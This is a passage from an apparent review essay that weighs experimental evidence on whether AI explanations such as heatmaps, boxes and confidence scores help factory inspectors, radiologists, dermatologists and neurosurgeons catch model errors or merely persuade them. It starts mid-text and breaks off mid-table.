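*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* reports such a test, run at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Workers had 35 minutes to judge 200 images of printed circuit boards, or about ten seconds per board. Twenty-eight of the boards had missing, wrong or faulty components. Beside each image, workers saw a picture of a faultless board and the model's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes,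 but not how accurate it was.

The final sample had 48 workers, randomly assigned to two groups. Twenty-two saw only the score, and 26 also saw an anomaly heatmap of the board.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good boards rejected | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Model's correct answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
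| Model's errors overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The workers' false-alarm rates, in the third row, follow from the two rows above it.

Both predictions held. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the model's correct answers and overruled more of its errors, and 19 of the 26 had a higher balanced accuracy than the model. Both groups took about five seconds per board. The measured gain was 7.7 percentage points, but with so few workers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 12. The researchers had excluded eight workers under rules set in advance, mostly for running out of time, and with all 56 included the gain was 8.1 points. Siemens funded one of the researchers but had no control over the study.

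The overruling percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the model made only five errors on the 200 boards, three false alarms and two misses. The 26 workers with heatmaps overruled these errors in 126 of 130 cases, and the 22 without heatmaps did so in 95 of 110. Everyone saw the same five errors, and most people recognised them even without a heatmap. Another model might make errors that are harder to spot, and recruiting more workers would not have reduced that uncertainty.

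Most of the improvement came from workers rejecting fewer of the model's correct answers. Workers with heatmaps made about three errors on average, compared with about 13 for workers with only the score. Better overruling of the model's wrong answers accounted for only about half an error of that difference. Most of the rest involved good boards that the model had correctly passed. Workers with only the score wrongly rejected about eight of those boards each, while workers with heatmaps rejected fewer than one.

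This result fits the theory poorly, because under the theory an explanation can't verify an all-clear. An anomaly heatmap may be an exception because it covers the whole board, so a worker who is unsure about a component can see whether the map shows a deviation there. But a worker who drops a suspicion because the map is blue is consulting the model again, not checking it independently. That helped accuracy here because the model was right on 97.5% of the boards.

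Even with heatmaps, workers rejected some correct alarms. They missed about two defects each on average, as many as the model did. Since they overruled nearly all the model's errors, almost all the defects they missed must have been ones that the model had flagged.

### The same boards without the expertise

If experts use heatmaps by comparing them with what they know, people without that knowledge should benefit less. The researchers repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They added a group that worked without the model, which their two experiments with experts had lacked. The final sample was 430 of the 861 people who had started.

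| | No model | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Model's correct answers followed | – | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Model's errors overruled | – | 65.8% | 79.1% |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as it had for the Siemens workers, so most of the benefit did not depend on years of factory experience. The picture of a faultless board probably gave people the knowledge they needed, because anyone can compare a highlighted corner with the same corner of the reference picture. This fits the idea that a heatmap helps by making the model's output easy to check, though a plain frame around the spot might have worked just as well.

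Expertise still made a large difference to the final result. Even with heatmaps, the online workers scored eight points below the model, so most of them would have done better to copy its answers.

### Chest X-rays

In early 2024, the same researchers had 113 radiologists in the United States judge 50 chest X-rays online, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. Again, some radiologists (61) saw only a score, while the other 52 also saw a heatmap, this time made with Grad-CAM. There was no equivalent of the faultless board, because healthy chests differ from one another.

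| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions reported | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| X-rays without lesions reported | 32% | 23% | 7% |
| Model's correct answers followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Model's errors overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The radiologists with heatmaps found no more lesions than those without, but they raised fewer false alarms, about ten each instead of 14. This was a real improvement in sensitivity, as d′ calculated from the average rates rises from about 1.8 to just over 2, roughly the same as the model's. The researchers suggest that both groups had a high detection rate because radiologists consider a missed lesion much worse than a false alarm.

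Only one of the two predictions held. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the model's correct answers, but they overruled slightly fewer of its errors. Here too the model had made five errors, three false alarms and two misses. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled these errors in 132 of 260 judgements (51%), and those without did so in 176 of 305 (58%). Even if every judgement were independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence that heatmaps made radiologists worse at overruling errors. It is no evidence for the prediction that heatmaps would make them better at it.

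As at Siemens, most of the gain came on images that the model had correctly cleared. Radiologists with only the score raised false alarms on about 12 of those 40 X-rays, and radiologists with heatmaps on seven or eight. A Grad-CAM map shows what counted towards a lesion and doesn't compare the lung with a healthy one, so it is harder to see how it could have helped them verify an all-clear. The maps may also have highlighted the wrong areas, since the researchers took their network from Saporta and colleagues' benchmark, where Grad-CAM located lung lesions far less accurately than radiologists did. Some radiologists may have given up a suspicion because the map highlighted something else, or the map may simply have made them more willing to accept the score.

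Whether the team beat the model depends on the measure. The average radiologist with heatmaps made about 10.5 errors on the 50 images, and the model made five. The radiologists still had higher balanced accuracy because they missed fewer lesions. Only seven of the images showed lesions, so on this measure finding one more lesion offsets about six false alarms. That weighting may well suit medicine. But the experiment had no group of radiologists working unaided, so it can't show complementary performance.

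The gain of 4.7 points was fairly robust to the choice of exclusion rules. It was 4.4 points among all 118 radiologists who finished, and it fell just short of statistical significance under one of seven alternative rules.

In both experiments, 14% of the images showed a hazard. According to the paper, lung nodules appear on roughly one chest X-ray in 500 in practice. The researchers expect this difference to matter little because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the gain would be as large when hazards are rare.

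### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

Perhaps the radiologists needed a better kind of explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) share Rudin's objection that a heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was.

One model names features that dermatologists already use to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and outlines them on the image. These include thick branched lines and black dots near the edge of a mole. The model first predicts which features are present, then reports melanoma if it finds at least two from the melanoma list. It therefore bases its diagnosis on the features it names, as Rudin advises. The outlines come from Grad-CAM and replace the usual coloured overlay, which dermatologists advising the project rejected because it hid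 the mole.

The researchers then asked 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, to judge the same images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. Each clinician saw 14 different images, half of them melanomas, plus one repeat. Average balanced accuracy was 66.2% without the model, 72.3% with its verdict and 73.2% with its verdict and explanations. The last increase could easily be due to chance. With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

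Confidence and trust rose more clearly. When clinicians saw explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses increased by about 12% and their trust in the model's decisions by about 18%. They also agreed with the model slightly more often. When the model was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this change could be due to chance. Agreement with wrong answers should have fallen if explanations had helped clinicians catch errors.

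Some evidence suggests that knowledge matters, as the argument would predict. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a special magnifier, tended to gain more from the explanations, although the correlation was weak. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did better with the model's verdict alone than with the explanations as well. Some explanations were hard for anyone to check. For harmless moles, the model's most common reason was "melanoma simulator", a label that one of the dermatologists who annotated the training images had used for most of them. Many participants disagreed with this label.

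Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, got a better result with a revised system. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged eight melanomas and eight harmless moles, first with the model's verdict and then, at least two weeks later, with explanations as well. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of a little under half an image per person that is unlikely to be due to chance. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

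The researchers offer several reasons for the difference from 2024. The new model was more accurate, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and they saw only the model's most confident explanation instead of all of them. A single explanation is quicker to check, so the result fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effects of the others. The dermatologists got better results with the new explanations even though these were less faithful by design. The new model predicts the diagnosis separately from the features it names, so those features no longer determine the verdict.

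In both studies, everyone saw the explanations last, on images they had already judged. The Siemens experiment avoided this weakness by using separate groups. The 2025 paper cites research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but practice with the task and the model could improve their judgement even if they recognised none of the images. A group that judged the images twice without explanations would have shown how much of the 2.8-point gain came from repetition.

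The 2025 study also tracked the dermatologists' eyes, which gives some idea of when they checked the model. When they saw only the model's verdict, their gaze settled on an average of 14.2 points if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. In both rounds, dermatologists looked harder at images when they disagreed with the model. That is sensible, but when a dermatologist and the model make the same mistake, no disagreement prompts a closer look.

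### Teaching people how the model behaves

An explanation could also help people learn which kinds of image the model gets wrong. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tried this with a model that detects pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. They used Bayesian Teaching, which treats explanation as a teacher choosing good examples.

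For each new X-ray, the method picks four images from the training data: a correct alarm, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a miss. It looks for a set from which a simulated learner would reach the model's verdict on the new image. In symbols:

P(D | verdict) ∝ P(verdict | D) × P(D)

D is a set of four examples. P(verdict | D) is the probability that a learner trained only on those four would give the model's verdict, and P(D) lets the designer favour some sets in advance. Folke and colleagues gave all sets of the required kind equal prior probability, drew 10,000 at random and chose one for which the learner was almost certain to agree with the model. They showed the examples with heatmaps of the model's probability of pneumothorax at each pixel. The model bases its verdict on those probabilities, so the maps were close to its actual computation.

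Seven radiology residents and one medical student took part. In the first task, they correctly predicted the model's verdict on an average of six out of eight images. Having already seen each image's heatmap made this easier, because a bright patch on a map of pneumothorax probabilities is a strong hint.

They then saw the model's verdicts on 16 more X-rays and decided whether they would certify the model for similar images. The researchers had chosen those 16 so that the model was wrong on half of them.

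| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 46 | 18 |
| **Model wrong** | 25 | 39 |

Participants certified the model in 72% of cases where it was right and 39% of cases where it was wrong. Folke and colleagues estimate that the odds of certification were about five times as high when the model was right, with a plausible range from two to eleven. They take this as a sign of appropriate trust.

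But the explanations may have had little to do with this result. Every participant saw heatmaps, so there was no comparison group without explanations, and adding the four examples made no reliable difference. A doctor who ignored the explanations and certified the model whenever its verdict matched their own diagnosis would also certify it more often when it was right. The participants mostly did this. Six of them recorded whether they agreed with each verdict, and their certification differed from their agreement in only eight of 96 decisions. In some of those eight, they wrote that the model had relied on the wrong part of the image, or that it did badly on lungs with signs of earlier surgery. Those comments describe the kind of checking that explanations are supposed to allow, but they were rare. In 16 of the 25 cases where participants certified a wrong verdict, they cited their agreement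 with it as a reason.

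## The case that explanations persuade more than they inform

An explanation can change what people do without helping them check the model's advice. When a model outlines a patch of lung and calls it pneumonia, the advice looks more considered than the word "pneumonia" alone. A doctor may follow it more readily for that reason alone, even when the patch is healthy. Researchers who take this view expect explanations to reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* instead predicted that heatmaps would reduce both.

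Higher accuracy doesn't settle the question, because persuasion alone raises accuracy when the model is usually right. Suppose a model judges 100 images and gets 90 right, and an inspector follows it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. An explanation could then have either of these effects:

| | No explanation | Explanation that only persuades | Explanation that informs |
|---|---|---|---|
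| Right answers followed, out of 90 | 72 | 81 | 81 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 82 | 87 |

Both explanations help, and only the ten images that the model got wrong distinguish them. Experiments usually contain few such images, and the one at Siemens had five.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early evidence for the argument. Participants classified reviews as positive or negative and answered law-school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. None of the tasks involved images, so the finding does not show how inspectors would respond to a heatmap.

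### Boxes and typical cases

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians who read chest X-rays. Of these, 132 were radiologists, according to *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America. The others worked in internal or emergency medicine, and most participants were still in training.

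Radiologists prepared the simulated AI's advice and drew its explanations, and the physicians read that the tool performed about as well as experts. Each physician judged eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. For each case, they looked at the X-ray and then saw the advice, which they could accept, edit or reject.

One group saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the tool had found it similar to the X-ray being read.

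| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians did very badly when the advice was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. But all the advice in the experiment came with an explanation, so physicians might have followed wrong advice just as often without one.

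The experiment can only compare the two kinds of explanation with each other, and the comparison is much less precise when the advice was wrong. In those cases, physicians shown boxes were correct in 45 of 191 judgements, and those shown typical X-rays in 62 of 238. Even if every judgement were independent, true accuracy with boxes could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 percentage points lower to six points higher than with typical X-rays. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few judgements with wrong advice to detect a difference.

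Their evidence for persuasion comes instead from a measure they call "simple trust", which divides how closely a physician's diagnosis matched the advice by the time the physician spent considering that advice. Quick agreement scores high, quick disagreement scores strongly negative, and slow decisions of either kind score near zero. The researchers interpret a high score as reliance without verification. Boxes produced more simple trust than typical X-rays did, whether the advice was right or wrong.

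But physicians may also have agreed quickly because the boxes let them check the advice quickly. A rib fracture is easy to overlook but much easier to confirm with a box around the rib. When the tool correctly reported one, 64% of physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with a typical X-ray. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. Without these two cases, the gap between the groups when the advice was right falls from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7. Much of the benefit of boxes therefore came from findings where a physician would gain most from knowing where to look.

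The idea that boxes made advice easier to check is less convincing when the advice was wrong. Physicians who saw boxes should then have caught more of the errors, but they were no more accurate than physicians who saw none, and they spent four seconds less on the wrong advice.

The effect of boxes also depended on the physician's specialty and on the confidence the tool displayed, which varied at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, physicians outside radiology did better with boxes than with typical X-rays only if the displayed confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that confident boxes particularly swayed the non-radiologists, and that radiologists were particularly sceptical of typical X-rays shown with low confidence. The physicians don't seem to have noticed these effects. The type of explanation had no clear effect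 on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so a hospital could not find out which display works better by asking its staff.

Boxes can still be worth using in a hospital. With advice that is right in six cases out of eight, the averages work out to an overall accuracy of about 75.5% for physicians with boxes, against 70.5% for the others. On the same averages, physicians with boxes would be more accurate as long as the advice was right more than a quarter of the time. The extra persuasion does more harm when a wrong answer hurts much more than a right one helps, or when the model's accuracy drops without anyone noticing, as can happen when a hospital installs a model trained elsewhere.

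### Adding a heatmap to a verdict

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare the AI's verdict plus an explanation with the verdict alone. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues made this comparison in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them in training. The neurosurgeons used MRI scans to decide whether each patient's glioma, a type of brain tumour, was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive form, or lower-grade.

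The neurosurgeons assessed each of 25 scans three times, first alone, then after seeing the model's prediction, and finally after also seeing a heatmap. Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added, though the last increase could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 88.0%, so the neurosurgeons did not reliably outperform it at any stage.

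Jin and colleagues also report how the 759 decisions changed from one stage to the next:

| | Alone | With verdict | With heatmap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, neurosurgeon right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Model right, neurosurgeon wrong | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Model wrong, neurosurgeon right | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Model wrong, neurosurgeon wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

When the neurosurgeons were right and the model was wrong, they switched to the model's answer after seeing it in eight of 50 cases. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched in only 36 of 94. They therefore missed more correct answers by rejecting the model's verdict than by accepting it, the opposite of what happened in the Johns Hopkins experiment. One likely reason is that these neurosurgeons had committed to an answer before seeing the model's.

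The heatmap then changed only 13 decisions. Eight moved towards the model's answer, six of them correctly, and five moved away from it, three of them correctly. So few changes are weak evidence that the heatmap persuaded or informed anyone. However, the neurosurgeons saw it only after answering twice, and Jin and colleagues warn that people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given. Showing the heatmap earlier might have had more effect, for better or worse.

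The result is probably not due to an unusually unfaithful heatmap. The researchers had compared 16 methods and chosen SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of the image, because it reflected the model's computation most accurately. The neurosurgeons questioned what the highlighted areas meant. One could not understand why the map highlighted a small area that might be dead tissue but ignored a larger area of dead tissue nearby. Another wanted to know why it highlighted places outside the tumour.

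Neurosurgeons were also more likely to want an explanation when they disagreed with the model, so they had the least reason to ask for one in the 39 cases where both were wrong from the start.

Richer explanations did not reliably help in a smaller experiment on breast ultrasound. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to classify images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images alone, then ten at each of four further stages:

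1. The model's diagnosis.
2. The diagnosis with a probability for each of the three classes.
3. The same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image.
4. The same, with separate marks for high-confidence and low-confidence areas.

More explanation did not always bring more trust or better diagnoses. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice should have improved results in the later stages, while tiredness would have worsened them. The model was right 81% of the time in testing, which suggests it gave only about two wrong answers in each set of ten.

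The set-up also made agreement the easier choice. Clinicians rated how far they agreed with the model and had to enter their own diagnosis only if the rating was below three out of five. Someone who felt neutral could move on to the next image.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a companion paper on the same kind of experiment, found that high confidence scores raised clinicians' trust but led them to over-rely on the model, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less inclined to agree with the model. Confidence scores, like visual explanations, can evidently persuade people.

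Explanations don't always increase reliance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated how far a pregnancy had advanced, first alone, then with a model's predictions and finally with explanations too. The explanations did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their stated trust in it. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, as they should if they were using the explanations to judge each case. The other clinicians' confidence changed little.

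Findings like these make it hard to argue that explanations generally push people towards the model's answer. There is broader support for the weaker claim that people like explanations more than they benefit from them. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that heatmap-type explanations were linked more often to clinicians' good opinions than to clear effects on their decisions.

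### Heatmaps from a model that is plainly wrong

If explanations inform people at all, they should do so when a heatmap clearly shows that the model is relying on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this by giving clinicians nine written cases of hospital patients, with chest X-rays, and asking whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

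Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models whose heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A comparable error in baggage screening would be a gun detector whose heatmap highlights the suitcase frame.

Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without any model (Medical Xpress, 2023). Predictions from a biased model cut their accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, or by about nine when heatmaps accompanied them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The heatmaps therefore recovered only about two points, which could be chance. A standard model with heatmaps raised accuracy by a little over four points, less than half the drop the biased model caused.

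Clinicians did no worse with these heatmaps than without them, so the trial doesn't show that explanations deepen over-reliance. But a visible sign that the model was bad was not enough to stop them from relying on it. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, most of whom don't interpret X-rays as their main job. They may not have known that a bright patch over a bone had nothing to do with pneumonia, or that a heatmap in the wrong place was a reason to doubt the diagnosis. If so, the heatmaps did not meet Fok and Weld's condition for a useful explanation.

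Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching, and trust*, also used a poor model, which was right on 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. They showed participants the heatmap before the model's verdict, so its influence can be separated from the verdict's. The participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them.

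| Average accuracy | Unaided | After heatmap | After verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, injury or disease present | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Radiographers, injury or disease present | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |
| Students, model wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, model wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When an image did contain a problem, accuracy fell after participants saw the heatmap, by more than chance would easily explain. Some participants had evidently found the problem unaided and then changed their minds. The heatmap included no diagnosis for them to agree with, yet students said it had changed their minds 23.5% of the time, and radiographers 14.3%. They may have dropped a suspicion because the heatmap's bright area was somewhere else.

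Rainey and colleagues expected that heatmaps might let people see when the model had looked in the wrong place. When the model was wrong, the students' accuracy fell after they saw the heatmap and again after they saw the verdict, though both falls could be due to chance. Their stated trust in AI also fell, by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups, but this general scepticism did not help them reject the model's wrong answers.

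The absolute figures deserve little weight. Many participants worked on mobile phones, and each received only three examinations. They judged the heatmaps one image at a time but the verdict for a whole examination, so part of the improvement after the verdict may come from seeing all the views together. The comparison between results before and after the heatmap is more reliable because it uses the same images.

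### Whether better presentation would help

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments tested bad explanations. Medical Xpress quotes Jabbour as saying that researchers still need to develop tools that communicate a model's reasons "in a way that they can understand". Jin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the neurosurgeons' comments and recommend combining the highlighted location with a written description of the feature and how it supports the verdict.

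That reply is plausible, but Chanda and colleagues tried something close to this recommendation in their 2024 melanoma study. The explanations raised clinicians' trust more clearly than their diagnostic accuracy, and clinicians agreed with the model's wrong verdicts at least as often as before. Their 2025 system did raise accuracy, so presentation may matter, but that result doesn't show whether dermatologists got better at catching the model's errors.

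Clearer explanations may even make the problem worse. A neurosurgeon who finds a heatmap confusing has some reason to look at the scan again. A fluent description of a feature that isn't there could remove that reason, unless the neurosurgeon checks the scan for the feature.

### Making people think first

Other researchers have kept the explanation and changed how people use it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which means arranging a task so that people have to think before accepting an answer. People had to decide on their own before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. In a task of choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not eliminate it. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy demanding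 mental work benefited most.

The neurosurgeon experiment suggests what the first of these designs might do in medical imaging. The neurosurgeons answered first and rarely gave up right answers, but they also kept 58 wrong answers that the model could have corrected. This evidence is tentative because no comparison group saw the verdict from the start. If the pattern holds, judging first suits work where the person is more reliable than the model on the images they disagree about. In this experiment the model was more reliable on those images, with 94 right answers to the neurosurgeons' 50 when they disagreed at the start.

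Designers have also proposed "frictional" displays, which deliberately slow people down, and two-sided explanations, which present evidence both for and against a finding. A two-sided explanation of a gun alarm might mark the shape that resembles a barrel and also the cable that could account for it. The screener then has to weigh the two readings. However, the explanation presents evidence against the model's verdict even when the verdict is right, and if that evidence is persuasive, the screener could clear a real gun.

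Any such design takes time. In the earlier example of 10,000 bags, a screener could view the 585 flagged images in about an hour and a half. Adding a ten-second pause to each would more than double that. Requiring the screener to judge every bag before seeing the model's output would take about 25 hours, which removes most of the reason for having the model at a busy checkpoint. A hospital might more easily accept the extra seconds when doctors are using a scan to decide whether to operate.

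People will also avoid the extra thought if it doesn't pay. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this in a formula that develops the same idea about effort as Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory. A person who wants the best return should accept the model's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI is the probability that the model is right, and P_H is the probability that the person would be right after judging the image independently. λ is the effort that judgment takes, γ is the reward for a correct decision, and β is the loss from a wrong one.

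In the earlier hypothetical case, careful inspection was right 97% of the time but took 1.5 points off the score, and a correct answer added 10. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold for accepting the model's answers is 0.97 − 1.5/10 = 0.82. The inspector therefore scores highest by accepting the answers of any model that is at least 82% accurate, even if careful inspection would be right much more often. This kind of over-reliance can occur without misplaced trust or a misleading explanation. The inspector may know exactly how accurate the model is and still find that checking its answers isn't worth the effort.

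Holstein and colleagues therefore propose a bonus for each correct answer the person reaches independently. In this example, a bonus of λ / P_H, or about 1.55 points, raises the threshold back to 0.97, so the inspector would rely on the model only when it is at least as likely as the inspector to be right.

They tested the idea on 180 people who sorted 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories, with a model's help and under a time limit. All three groups could earn at most £1.80:

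| | Any correct answer | Extra for a correct independent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the model's confidence was low |

The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of person and model. The fixed bonus encouraged people to pursue the extra money at the expense of accuracy, because it rewarded them for working alone even on images where the model was better.

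Inspectors are not paid by the image, and an employer can reward a correct independent judgement only if somebody knows the right answer. Airports know the answer when they insert stored hazards into images of passengers' bags. They could reward screeners who overrule the AI's mistaken all-clear on those images, although screeners might then learn to spot the insertions instead of the hazards.

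## The case for confidence scores and division of labour instead

Some researchers expect a team's results to depend mainly on how the model expresses its confidence, which images a person sees, and whether the person judges them before or after the model. They think these choices matter more than whether explanations inform or persuade, and that a heatmap adds little once a designer has made them.

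In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* presents this view to general readers. It starts from the finding that people working with a very accurate model often do worse than the model alone, because they overrule it too often. A person who is responsible for a decision wants to contribute to it, and just approving the model's answers feels wrong. Highlighting the parts of the image that the model weighted most doesn't tell that person when to accept its answer. The article suggests showing the model's confidence in simple categories, such as low, medium and high. It also suggests processing images automatically when the model is confident and sending the rest to a person. It still describes explanations as useful when they guide behaviour, for example by listing the kinds of object the model handles badly.

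### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

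| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually improved people's results, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The exceptions were mostly tasks at which people were better than the AI. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In the same researchers' experiment with fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust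 themselves. If so, it will become harder for a team to outperform both the inspector and the model as models become more accurate than inspectors.

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) gave radiologists in training both a risk score and a heatmap from an AI model. Even with this help, the trainees performed well below the model alone, which scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing. Junior residents went from 0.84 unaided to 0.86 with help, and senior residents from 0.85 to 0.88, but both increases could be due to chance. Nobody saw the score without the heatmap, so the study can't show what either contributed.

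In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to team performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to give them less attention. But confidence scores made no significant difference either, which weakens the case for replacing explanations with them. Both findings are weak evidence because they come from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and models. The Siemens experiment is a better test of heatmaps because both groups saw a score and only one saw a heatmap, which helped considerably.

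The evidence for dividing the work was limited in 2024. Only three of the experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average g was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Teams that divided the work did better on both comparisons. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, which counts against the claim that they add little. However, Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. The restriction to generative AI also leaves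 out the classifiers and object detectors common in hazard inspection.

### How radiologists weigh a probability

A confidence score is useful to a person only if they can combine it sensibly with their own judgement. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 227 radiologists could do this when judging chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the model's probability for each abnormality, or with both. They saw no heatmaps or other explanations. Beforehand, they read about the model's accuracy and looked at its output for 50 example patients. The researchers scored the radiologists' answers against the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

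The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the model's by 18% but did not make them more accurate on average. The probabilities improved accuracy when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent. They reduced it when the model was uncertain, or when radiologists were already confident from their own reading that nothing was wrong. Clinical history, which the model did not have, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' assessment.

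Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, which are the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = b × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

An ideal radiologist would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. The real radiologists gave about the right weight to their own reading but too little to the AI's evidence. They also treated the two readings as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

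In a hypothetical case, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%. On its own, the AI's output would multiply the odds of disease by 4. But the AI is responding largely to the same shadow, so its output should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

| | Calculation | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct combination | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
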